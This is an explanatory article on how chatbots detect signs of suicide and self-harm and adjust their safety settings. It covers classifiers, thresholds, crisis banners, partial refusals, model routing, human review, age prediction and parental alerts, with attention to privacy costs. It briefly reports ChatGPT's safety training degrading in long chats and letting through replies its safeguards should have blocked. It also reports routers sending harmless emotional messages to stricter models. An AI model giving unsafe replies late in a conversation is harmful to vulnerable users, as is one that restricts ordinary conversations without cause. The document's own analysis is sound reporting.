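# Crisis detection in chatbots: how safety settings adapt to signs of distress, and what that costs in privacy

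## What crisis classifiers are and why chatbots use them

A crisis classifier is an AI model that scores text for signs of suicide or self-harm risk and triggers an action when the score passes a set threshold. Chatbot companies run these classifiers on live conversations, alongside the much larger model that writes the replies. Anthropic uses one in its chatbot Claude to show a crisis banner with helplines and other support. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses automated detection to block unsafe replies, to pass a distressed user's messages to a different model and, in some cases, to start a process that ends with a message to a parent or friend. Hundreds of millions of people use these products, and some write about wanting to die. Staff could not read every message, and the model that writes the replies sometimes fails to follow its safety training, so the companies add a second model as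 a check.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) notes that an ordinary-looking request can carry a very different meaning after earlier signs of distress. This makes crises hard to detect. Suppose a user asks a chatbot for help finding a new home for their dog before the weekend. Read alone, this is a request about pets, and a list of rescue charities answers it well. But if the same user wrote twenty minutes earlier that they could no longer see a reason to carry on, giving away the dog might be part of putting their affairs in order before a suicide attempt. It might also still be an ordinary request about a pet, since people in despair move to flats that don't allow dogs too.

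Both messages are signals, meaning anything the system treats as evidence about a user's state, from one sentence to months of use. Safety defaults are the protective settings a chatbot applies unless the user or the system changes them. They control, for example, which requests the chatbot declines, when it shows helplines and whether it remembers earlier chats. A signal can tighten these defaults for one reply or for a whole account.

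### Five levels of signal

How a crisis classifier interprets a message depends on how much context it considers. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, distinguishes five levels: the single message, the conversation, several conversations, the account, and information from outside the service.

A filter that checks single messages lets the dog request through. It may catch the earlier message about despair if the user put it plainly enough. All the companies that Saltz and Leibowicz discuss have at least this kind of filter. A system that analyzes the whole conversation can connect the two messages, though doing so reliably has proved difficult. OpenAI, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), acknowledged that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might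 point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicide and then, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have stopped.

If the user closes the chat and asks about the dog in a new one the next morning, the system can't take the earlier despair into account unless it has kept a record. In May 2026, OpenAI described how it addresses this with safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about earlier risk that later conversations can draw on.

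Age, which users state or the company estimates, is the clearest example of account-level information. It changes the default settings for every conversation, even though it isn't evidence of distress. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a system that automatically places anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a version with stronger protections. Chatbots seldom have outside information, such as a medical record or a worried relative's call. Saltz and Leibowicz add that most AI systems lack a safe way to ask for medical history that would comply with US health privacy law.

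Looking beyond a single message generally takes more personal data. A message filter can discard each message after scoring it, but a system that connects a user's despair on Tuesday with their mention of a dog on Wednesday has to store, at least overnight, a record that this particular person was in despair.

### What the signals are signs of

Clinicians treat suicide risk as a range. The study *Assessment of Latent Subgroups With Suicidal Ideation and Suicidal Behavior* used a research interview that briefly defines most of this range. Passive suicidal ideation means thoughts about death or a wish not to exist. Active ideation means thoughts about suicidal behaviour, and planning means thinking about a specific method, time and place. Intent, preparation and an attempt are further along the range. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that people move in both directions, sometimes within a single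 conversation. A risk score that was right at the tenth message may therefore be wrong by the thirtieth.

Non-suicidal self-injury is deliberate self-harm without intent to die, often to relieve acute emotional pain. It calls for somewhat different help than suicidal thoughts do. Dialectical behaviour therapy, one of the better-supported treatments for both, teaches people who self-injure other ways to cope with the pain. People with suicidal thoughts may need more intensive safety planning, which involves a written agreement on warning signs, coping strategies and whom to contact. Classifiers still tend to group the two together. Anthropic's does, and so does Llama Guard, a safety model that Meta offers to developers. This is partly justified because the two often occur in the same people and a few lines of text may not reveal intent.

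Many of the signs of suicide risk that clinicians listen for don't mention death. According to one influential theory, feeling like a burden on others and feeling that one doesn't belong anywhere can together lead to a desire for suicide. Someone who tells a chatbot that they have felt cut off from people lately is showing a sign of this kind, but nearly everyone who is lonely shows it too.

Saltz and Leibowicz report that earlier suicide attempts and self-injury are the most reliable indicators of future risk, but users usually don't mention them, and a chatbot has no other way to learn of them. However, *Risk and protective factors for suicidal ideation and suicide attempts*, a meta-analysis of 22 longitudinal studies of Chinese university students, found that earlier ideation was the strongest predictor of later ideation, multiplying the odds by about 3.4, while the link with earlier attempts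 was not statistically significant. The estimate for attempts was very imprecise (0.76 to 8.31 times the odds), and the outcome was suicidal thoughts, so the finding does little to weaken the clinical view that earlier attempts predict death by suicide.

### Detecting thoughts and predicting attempts

Detecting suicidal ideation means establishing that someone is expressing suicidal thoughts now, while predicting an attempt means forecasting what that person will do later. People often use the phrase "identifying people at risk" for both, but the difference matters a good deal for what a chatbot can reasonably do. A careful reader can check detection against the text, whereas fifty years of risk scales have not made prediction accurate.

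Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They found that the algorithms predicted these outcomes no better than traditional scales. Depending on the outcome and the study design, only 6% to 17% of the people whom an algorithm marked as high risk went on to harm themselves or die by suicide during the follow-up. Spittal and colleagues concluded that such tools are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, made a similar point about clinical judgment. Saltz and Leibowicz quote him as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

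The review is at most indirect evidence against crisis classifiers. Its algorithms worked largely from health records and registries, and Spittal and colleagues left out studies whose only outcome was suicidal ideation, which is what a chatbot's classifier tries to detect. The review still limits what a company can infer from a flag, which is evidence that someone has written something worrying but only weak evidence about what they will do next. That may be enough to justify a crisis banner, because it is reasonable to offer a helpline to anyone who is thinking about suicide. Alerting a relative or sending the police makes sense mainly if serious harm is likely soon, so a company that does either is relying on a prediction.

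### How to describe a classifier's mistakes

A classifier can miss a real case or flag a harmless one. Lowering its threshold, the score at which it acts, catches more real cases but also raises more false alarms. In August 2025 OpenAI said that some content it should have blocked had gotten through, usually because a classifier had underestimated how severe it was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds in response.

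Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. A reviewer who opens a flagged conversation wants to know something else, namely how likely the flag is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real. (Engineers usually call it precision, and call sensitivity recall.)

Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real cases are among those the classifier examines. If real cases are very rare, even a small error rate on the harmless ones can produce more false alarms than true ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Spittal and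 colleagues compared how a hypothetical algorithm of fixed quality would perform in two groups. It would be right for 0.1% of the people it flagged when predicting suicide in the general population, and for 66% when predicting further self-harm among patients just discharged from hospital after self-harm.

All of these measures depend on what counts as a real case, and companies may define that differently. Anthropic built its classifier to flag fictional scenarios centred on suicide or self-harm as well as possible suicidal ideation. If the banner appears while a novelist is drafting a chapter about suicide, the flag is correct by Anthropic's standard but a false alarm by a standard that counts only people in danger. An accuracy figure therefore means almost nothing without a definition of what the classifier is supposed to detect.

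### How common these conversations are

In an initial analysis published on October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent.

The two figures measure different things. The figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it would probably exclude someone who writes that they wish they could sleep and never wake up. The figure for messages also includes implicit signs and ideation short of a plan. Neither measures how many people went on to attempt suicide. OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed, because even small differences in measurement affect the result when events are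 this rare. The estimates are also somewhat circular, because the company has to estimate how rare the cases are with detection tools whose reliability depends on that rarity.

Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a lot of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. If the 0.15% still held, that would be roughly 1.35 million people a week. Newer measurements are hard to find. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reported more than a million such users a week, still using data from the previous October.

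### Earlier systems

Automatic crisis detection is older than its use in chatbots. Search engines have shown helpline details above the results of suicide-related searches for more than a decade. They respond to a single message, and the response is mild, since the user sees a phone number and nobody else is told.

In October 2014, the British helpline charity Samaritans launched Samaritans Radar, an app that scanned the posts of people its users followed on Twitter and emailed the users when it found worrying phrases. Users signed up for the app, but the people whose posts it scanned had not agreed to this and generally did not know about it. Critics pointed out that an alert could reach a stalker as easily as a friend, and the charity suspended the app within two weeks. In 2017, Facebook began using machine learning to find posts and live videos that suggested suicidal thoughts. Its staff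 reviewed what the software found and could contact emergency services. Facebook did not use the system in the European Union, where privacy law was stricter.

Chatbots differ from Twitter and Facebook in two ways that matter for crisis detection. First, many people write to a chatbot precisely because no other person is there, whereas social media posts have an audience. Second, the company that detects the distress also produces the reply, so it can help or harm the person through what the chatbot says, as well as by adding a notice or telling someone.

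### Changes since August 2025

OpenAI had trained the models behind ChatGPT since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with support. These safeguards drew wide attention in the last week of August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that spring, sued the company over his death. On August 26, OpenAI publicly described its safeguards and their weaknesses, writing that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had led it to do so earlier than planned. It also said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

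A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day programme. It included parental controls with alerts about a teenager in distress, and model routing, which would pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to a slower reasoning model that follows safety guidelines more consistently. Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots that people had also blamed for teenagers' suicides, had already introduced similar parental controls in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. On September 16, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages, according to iPhone in Canada's *ChatGPT Gets Teen Safety Mode with Age Prediction, Parental Controls* (2025). OpenAI released the parental controls later that month.

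OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) records that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to better recognise distress. In December Anthropic described its own classifier and banner. Claude's crisis messages can now also offer a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through moments when suicidal thoughts come up.

By late February 2026, a court had coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had said they would file more. On May 7, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional feature that lets adults name one person for the company to notify if its systems and then its human reviewers see a serious safety concern. OpenAI had floated the idea in its first post of the previous August. A week after the launch, the company described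 safety summaries. ChatGPT for Teens followed on August 18, 2026, almost exactly a year after the Raine family sued.

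## How chatbots detect distress and change their replies

Most features companies have added since August 2025 start with a classifier's score. A high enough score may trigger an on-screen notice, a switch to a different model or a review by a staff member.

### One message through the system

Suppose a user has spent an hour asking a chatbot about a difficult manager and then types, "I don't see the point of any of this any more." The conversational model, which writes the replies, receives the message together with the earlier conversation and the company's standing instructions. A crisis classifier receives it too, alone or with some of what came before, and returns a number, say 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the company has set the threshold at 0.5, the app shows helplines next to the reply. If the threshold is 0.7, the user sees only the reply. (These figures are purely illustrative,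 since companies keep theirs to themselves.)

The score roughly measures how closely the text resembles the examples that developers labelled as concerning when they trained the classifier. A score of 0.62 therefore doesn't mean that there is a 62% chance the user is suicidal. One possible source of such a score is Meta's Llama Guard, a language model whose only task is to classify a text as safe or unsafe and, if it is unsafe, to name the category of harm. Suicide and self-harm is category S11, as Saltz and Leibowicz note. A developer can use the probability that Llama Guard gives to the answer "unsafe" as the score.

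Classifiers can also check a chatbot's replies before it sends them. OpenAI uses them to block replies that go against its models' safety training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who haven't logged in. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), its classifiers assess images and audio as well as text.

The actions a classifier can trigger depend on when it runs. The system must pass a message to a different model before a reply is generated, but it can block a reply only once there is a draft to check. It can show a banner alongside the reply. A human reviewer may open the conversation much later, after the user has logged off.

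### Why products use both a classifier and a trained model

The conversational model also responds to distress without a classifier's help, because its developer has trained it to. Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour here in two ways. It gives Claude a system prompt, a public set of instructions that Claude receives before every conversation in the app. It also uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model during training for appropriate answers. Anthropic defines "appropriate" partly from people's stated preferences between answers and partly from data it generates to reflect the character it wants Claude to have.

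OpenAI writes detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and good and bad replies to them. More than 170 clinicians contributed in 2025, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the models' replies. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Training can hardly be more precise than the judgments behind it, so some apparent model errors may reflect disagreement about the right reply.

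A trained model can ask users what they mean, which a classifier can't do. For example, it can ask whether the person with the difficult manager is talking about the job or about not wanting to live. But the model's training doesn't produce a score that other software can act on. A company needs a separate output if it wants to show a helpline in a fixed place on the screen or count how often users seem to be in crisis.

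A classifier is also easier to adjust. Engineers can lower its threshold without retraining the conversational model or changing how that model handles everything else. Because the classifier runs separately, it can still flag distress late in a long chat, when the conversational model's safety training may have become less effective.

Trained behaviour and automated detection also differ in where they apply. Trained behaviour comes with the model, including in apps that other developers build on it. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm describes automated detection as part of Anthropic's own consumer app. Meta lets developers who build on its Llama models decide whether to switch on blocking or banners. So someone who uses a model through another developer's app may get the model's usual sympathetic reply without a classifier checking for signs of distress.

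Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* tells users that the banner comes from "a separate detection system", not from Claude directly. A banner can therefore appear above a cheerful reply about the plot of a novel, and Claude can express concern without a banner appearing. Having a second check seems worth these mismatches, provided the two systems tend to miss different messages. The second check adds nothing if a user hints at suicide so indirectly that neither system detects it, and there appears to be no public figure for how often that happens.

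### Crisis banners

A crisis banner is the mildest response, and Claude's is the best documented. Anthropic's protocol lists possible suicidal thoughts, fiction about suicide and requests for advice on helping somebody else among the triggers. A suicidal person, a novelist and a worried friend can all see the same banner, so its appearance is weak evidence of how the system has assessed any one of them.

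Anthropic has deliberately accepted this breadth, telling users it would rather offer support that turns out to be unnecessary than miss someone who could use it. That's a reasonable choice for a notice the user can dismiss, especially since neither using nor ignoring the resources affects the account. It would be much harder to defend if the same flag sent a message to the user's family.

The helplines come from ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified services in more than 170 countries, and they vary with the user's location. The banner may also offer a digital safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that builds free mental health tools. Making the plan takes about five minutes and requires no account. Koko guides the user through the usual parts one at a time, including ways to make their surroundings safer. Neither Koko nor the helplines receive anything from the Claude conversation.

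Koko's safety plan partly answers a clinical objection to banners. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988, the US crisis line, isn't a safety plan. But a clinician normally works out the plan with the patient, and Koko's users make theirs alone. The timing is also a problem, because Anthropic advises people to make a plan when they are feeling a little steadier, and the banner tends to appear while they are distressed.

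After a user sees Claude's banner, it won't appear again for about two hours, so a novelist doesn't get a notice after every paragraph. But someone who dismisses the banner while working on a short story, then writes about their own despair an hour later, won't get a second one. Any mention of a helpline then depends on Claude's trained behaviour.

Google has made the opposite choice for Gemini. Jones Bell and Richardson (2026), in *An update on our mental health work*, describe two levels of response. When a conversation suggests that the user may need information about mental health, Gemini shows a "Help is available" module. When it indicates a potential crisis related to suicide or self-harm, Gemini shows a simplified interface from which the user can call, text or chat with a hotline, or visit its website. Once this interface appears, the option to reach professional help stays visible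 for the rest of the conversation. A persistent notice makes more sense for a response reserved for apparent crises than for one that also covers fiction. The announcement does not say whether a single classifier with two thresholds drives both levels.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, and the app can also display a "Help is available" message. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes localised helplines that users can contact in one click. ThroughLine provides the helplines for both ChatGPT and Claude, and their banners differ mainly in when they appear and how long they stay.

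Companion apps already had banners of this sort before the changes of August 2025. In December 2024, Character.AI said it would show a pop-up for the national suicide prevention lifeline in some cases when it detected language referring to suicide or self-harm, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024).

### Refusing only the dangerous part

Older safety training tended to make a model either answer a request in full or decline it. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completion, which trains the model to be as helpful as it can within safety limits. The model may give a partial answer, or a general one that leaves out unsafe detail. In May 2026, OpenAI described the approach as refusing the unsafe parts of a request and responding cautiously where the model can safely do so.

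Suppose a user writes that they have been thinking about suicide, and asks both how to tell their sister and for details of a method. A model trained this way should help with what to say to the sister, withhold the details and encourage the user to get support. A model that declined the whole message would also withhold the details, but it would leave the user without help in telling their sister, the one part of the request that might get another person involved.

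The model's own interpretation of the request triggers safe completion, so no classifier or threshold is needed. That interpretation takes into account what the user said earlier in the conversation and, since May 2026, any safety summary from a previous conversation. Safe completion applies to a single reply, but the same history is available for the next reply and will often lead to the same caution. Users get no separate notice when the model leaves something out, so they learn of it only if the reply mentions it.

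The weakness of this method is that the model may misjudge which part of a request is dangerous, with no refusal to fall back on. This is one reason OpenAI also runs classifiers on the finished reply. Blocking the whole reply is cruder but needs only a score. CHAI's *Safety Center* describes such a system in CHAI, a companion app for adults. The app scans every user message in real time for self-harm content and, when it finds some, either sends no reply or substitutes a safer one. If the user has expressed an intention to self-harm, the app also shows a notification with crisis services. The page does not mention telling users that a reply is a substitute.

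Clinical practice gives some reason to prefer the partial answer. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that ending a conversation and displaying a crisis number isn't necessarily adequate support. Meta reached a similar view after more than 75 clinicians reviewed its chatbot's answers to hundreds of prompts. Meta says in *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) that it is using their feedback to make sure Meta AI acknowledges a teenager's feelings and doesn't end the conversation too abruptly.

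A company's policy on responding to distress can be a poor guide to what its chatbot does. In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz summarised Google's policy as redirecting high-probability cases to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. But when they sent Gemini a query about self-injury that month, it replied at length with sympathy, coping techniques and helplines. The query may have scored below Google's threshold for high probability, or the policy may have described only part of the system.

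### Model routing

Model routing changes which model writes the reply. ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models according to the conversation. In September 2025, OpenAI announced safety routing, which used the same router to send distressed users to a reasoning model, whichever model they had picked. OpenAI had trained its reasoning models with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to work through written safety guidelines before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, these models were also harder to manipulate.

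Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, gave more detail later that month in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). ChatGPT routes each message separately, and the switch away from the default model is temporary. If a user writes about a bereavement and then asks for a soup recipe, the stricter model may answer the first message and the default model the second. ChatGPT will name the active model if the user asks. Otherwise, it does not tell users about the switch, according to the news site The Decoder.

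By October OpenAI had changed its router to send sensitive parts of conversations to GPT-5 Instant, a fast model, when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or left the choice to ChatGPT. OpenAI said it wanted to give helpful responses more quickly. Reasoning models take time to answer, and someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts shouldn't have to wait long for a reply. The change gave up some of the benefit that OpenAI had claimed for routing a month earlier, unless the faster model had become good enough at these conversations. OpenAI may have been willing to make the change because of the update to ChatGPT's default model at the start of October.

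The trigger also seems to have widened. OpenAI's first announcement gave acute distress as its example, while Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", which could cover a large share of personal conversation. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* said it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. The Decoder described a user's technical analysis in which harmless emotional messages, and even questions about the model's own persona, often went to a stricter variant. One user's tests of a feature OpenAI was still trying out can't establish how often this happened, but they suggest the router acted on much more than signs of crisis. Some users found the switching patronising.

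These descriptions all date from autumn 2025 and name models that OpenAI has since replaced. By May 2026 the default model was GPT-5.5 Instant. Per-message routing is well documented, but it is harder to establish which model takes over for a distressed user in late 2026.

### Break reminders

ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions. OpenAI lists these reminders among its safeguards for vulnerable people, but session length triggers them. A reminder can therefore appear for someone who has been debugging code all afternoon but not for someone in acute distress who closes the app after five minutes. Users see the reminder, but the model's behaviour doesn't change. OpenAI did not specify what counts as a very long session when it introduced the reminders.

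California now requires chatbot platforms to give minors periodic reminders to take a break, according to *AB 2023* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Pi, a companion chatbot for adults, can impose a stronger kind of break. Under Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), it may temporarily pause a conversation after pointing the user to crisis resources. Unlike a periodic reminder, this pause responds to what the user wrote. It may end an exchange that was making matters worse, but it also takes away the chatbot when the user may have nobody else to talk to. Inflection AI doesn't specify how long the pause lasts or which cases call for one.

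### Human review

In a few cases, a person reviews the conversation that the classifier flags. In August 2025, OpenAI described how it handled users who seemed to be planning to harm others. Its systems sent their conversations to a small team that was trained in the company's usage policies and could ban accounts. The team could refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes triage in which some cases receive detailed human review, while those with low enough risk are dismissed or moved down the queue. Users can appeal a ban.

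The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police. Its staff now review flagged conversations before the company alerts a teenager's parents or an adult's Trusted Contact. Meta also has people check every teenager's chat that its system flags before alerting a parent.

Human review can remove some false alarms, but it can't recover cases the classifier missed, because reviewers see only what the classifier flags. How many false alarms it removes depends on the reviewers' instructions. Meta has chosen to alert the parent when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, accepting that some alerts will have no real cause. Under that rule, reviewers will filter out obvious mistakes, such as a figure of speech taken literally, but let through most of the cases that are hard to judge.

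Anthropic's protocol uses its internal response procedures only for concerns that reach the company by other routes, such as a user report or a third-party referral. Staff then assess how specific and imminent the risk of suicide is. The protocol doesn't mention anyone reading a conversation because the suicide classifier flagged it, though this may still happen.

Users may find it hard to tell whether anyone has read their messages. They can see a banner, and they can ask which model wrote a routed reply, but a review can happen without any change on the screen. OpenAI did not say in its August 2025 post whether it tells users that a reviewer has opened their conversation.

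In February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly with human support. But in July, Meta announced that it was building a way to contact emergency services if a conversation with Meta AI suggested that an adult or teenager was at imminent risk of suicide. Meta already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025.

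### How the products compare

Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, from June 2026, groups these practices into six common types of response, which it calls interventions. They range from referring a person to a crisis hotline to using therapeutic techniques such as grounding, which directs the person's attention to their immediate surroundings, for example by asking them to name five things they can see. The categories are based on what company representatives told a workshop in March and on the organisation's own analysis. They cover what companies are trying, and Partnership on AI lists finding out what works, and why, among the problems still to solve.

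The organisation also separates three layers at which companies can act. The model layer covers what a developer trains the model to do, including safe completion. The product layer covers what the user sees, such as a banner. The policy layer covers the rules for automated and human review. Companies that look similar at one layer can differ a lot at another. For example, Claude and ChatGPT both combine trained behaviour with a visible helpline notice, but only OpenAI describes per-message routing in its product.

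The table below compares seven products, mostly from their makers' own documents.

| Product | What triggers a response | What changes | How long it lasts | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Possible suicidal thoughts or self-harm, fiction centred on them, or concern for someone else | Banner with local helplines and a safety plan tool; supportive reply | Banner doesn't reappear for about two hours | The banner, which the user can dismiss |
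| ChatGPT | Suicidal intent or requests for self-harm information; for routing, sensitive and emotional topics | Helpline message, partial refusal, sometimes a different model | Routing applies to one message at a time | Helplines; the model's name only if the user asks |
| Gemini | A possible need for mental health information, or a potential crisis | Help module, or one-touch contact with a hotline | Crisis option stays for the rest of the conversation | The module or crisis interface |
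| Meta AI | A teenager's suggestion of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | Helplines and encouragement to talk to a trusted adult; possible alert to a supervising parent | Not specified | Helplines and encouragement |
| Grok | Explicit mentions of self-harm, according to outside testing | Crisis resources, reportedly inconsistent | Not specified | Resources, when they appear |
| CHAI | Self-harm content in any user message | No reply or a substitute reply; crisis notification | Not specified | The notification; labelling of substitutes not specified |
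| Pi | Content about suicide or self-harm | Acknowledgement of distress and local helplines; sometimes a pause | Pause is temporary | Helplines and the pause |

Meta's published description is mostly about teenagers. It covers how Meta AI responds when a teenager appears to be thinking about suicide and what supervising parents may learn. It gives much less detail about adults, apart from the planned contact with emergency services. Adults may well have a similar experience, since a model trained to give a helpline to a 16-year-old can also give one to a 30-year-old.

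Grok is the hardest of the seven to describe because there seems to be no public account of how it detects a crisis. Its maker, formerly called xAI, classes self-harm as a "critical harm" in its acceptable use policy, as Saltz and Leibowicz report, and prohibits using Grok to promote or facilitate it. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, which now govern Grok, set a minimum age of 13 and require a parent's permission up to 17. When the child-safety nonprofit Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok, it found that the chatbot directed users to resources or trusted adults only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. Those results date from January, and the company has released new models since. Grok is open to teenagers, while Claude, CHAI and Pi are for adults only, so one would expect its maker to explain its safeguards more fully than theirs do.

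The companion apps vary too. CHAI interferes with the reply itself, Pi may stop the conversation for a while, and Replika offers a way to get help that doesn't depend on detection. An older post from Replika describes a "Get Help" button above the text box, with nine categories that include "I am in crisis". Replika's help page tells anyone in immediate danger to leave the app and call emergency services. Because the user chooses to press the button, the app doesn't need to scan messages and can't mistake a short story for a confession. But the button doesn't help someone who is too distressed to press it or doesn't think they are in crisis.

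### What companies do not publish

More of this information is public than in early 2025, partly because of a California law. *AB 1988*, by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that the law requires operators of companion chatbots to publish details of their protocols. Pi's protocol cites the law. But a company can describe its protocol without disclosing how well it works. Saltz and Leibowicz found that nearly all the major developers had a public policy on self-harm, but were much less consistent in explaining clearly how they detected it or measured success.

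Anthropic's protocol identifies the kinds of conversation that bring up the banner and the organisation that supplies the helplines. It also commits the company to evaluating its detection systems regularly, but it includes no threshold or error rate. OpenAI has acknowledged in a post that it must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of real cases, but the post gives no figure for either. OpenAI did report how often its models' replies met its own standards, but that doesn't measure how well it detects distress. A model could reply well in 95% of test conversations while a separate classifier missed half the users who needed a banner.

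Public descriptions of these systems also omit more basic details. Anthropic says its classifier scans "active conversations", which doesn't specify how many earlier messages count towards each score. The descriptions also don't include how often banners appear, or how many of the people who see one are in any danger. OpenAI adjusted its blocking thresholds in 2025 without publishing the old or new values, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the change was.

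There are some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing a precise threshold, or examples of messages that fall just below it, could help people word a request so that it gets through. Saltz and Leibowicz also cite legal sensitivity and competition as reasons companies share little with one another. But publishing overall error rates wouldn't help anyone evade a classifier. Knowing that it misses one real case in five, say, would help clinicians and regulators judge how far to rely on it.

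Without such figures, outside researchers have to send test messages and observe the replies. If no banner appears, the classifier may have given the message a low score, or the score may have fallen just short of a high threshold. With Claude, the banner may also be absent because it already appeared within the previous two hours.

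## How predicted age changes an account's settings

OpenAI uses both the age users state and age prediction to decide which ChatGPT accounts get the stricter defaults for under-18s. Age prediction estimates from patterns of use whether an account belongs to a minor.

### How ChatGPT estimates age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model combines the age the user gave with how long the account has existed, what times of day the user is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user talks about as a signal.

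None of these signals is strong evidence of age on its own. Questions about fractions at five in the afternoon could come from a 13-year-old or from a parent helping with homework. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* suggested that adults with new accounts or late-night habits might also end up in the teen version. The system can also mistake a child for an adult. Built In's *Can ChatGPT Guess Your Age?* gives the example of a shared family computer, where earlier use by adults can mislead the system.

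The estimate can override a stated date of birth, and it can change. Someone who signed up as a 30-year-old and has used the adult version for a year may therefore be moved to ChatGPT for Teens. They keep their account and get an email and a prompt to verify their age. They can see their age category in their settings but can't edit their birth date there.

### What changes in ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a risk assessment from October 2026, explains that teenagers use the same app and the same model as adults. What differs is a set of extra instructions, classifiers, settings and on-screen features, which ChatGPT switches on when OpenAI knows or suspects that a user is between 13 and 17. The institute is part of Common Sense Media. The main changes, drawn from OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens* and the company's other pages, are these:

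- ChatGPT shows less graphic violence, fewer depictions of self-harm, and less content that promotes risky viral challenges, unhealthy dieting or extreme beauty standards.
- It restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play.
- The model is supposed to avoid romantic language, and not to encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.
- Reminders encourage breaks and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool. Another may appear before the user uploads an image, in case it contains sensitive information.
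- Homework reminders steer the user towards Study mode, which gives hints and step-by-step guidance.
- OpenAI doesn't currently show ads to teenagers, and its Atlas browser hides explicit links in their search results, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*.

An adult novelist whom the system misclassifies may therefore get less help with a chapter about self-harm.

Predicted age changes the settings for personal data much less than the settings for what users see. By default, OpenAI can use teenagers' conversations to improve its models, just as it can use adults' conversations, and ChatGPT can draw on saved memories in most regions. A new California law will require stricter advertising settings for teenagers in that state.

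### Parental controls and alerts

Age prediction can move a teenager into the teen version, but a parent or guardian can receive alerts only after linking accounts with the teenager. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either of them can send an invitation by phone number or email address, and the other must accept it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but each teenager can link to only one parent.

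The parent can then set quiet hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and switch off features such as voice, image generation, saved memories and the use of conversations for training. By default, most features are on and no quiet hours are set. The teenager can see the settings but not change them. Some changes apply only to new conversations. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes that the Family Online Safety Institute found delays in enforcement when it tested the earlier controls in November 2025.

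Linking also turns on safety alerts. If OpenAI's systems detect potential self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation, and the company contacts the parent if there are signs of acute distress, as OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* describes. Since September 2026, reviewers have also checked for behaviour associated with disordered eating. A parent may also receive a notification if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence. (Adults have a separate, optional feature, Trusted Contact.)

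The alert arrives by email, text message or push notification. It briefly describes the type of concern and may include support resources, but it contains no part of the chat, and OpenAI's support staff can't provide a transcript. This protects some of the teenager's privacy, but it leaves the parent to start a difficult conversation knowing very little. The alerts the Youth AI Safety Institute received in its tests didn't give the time of the chat.

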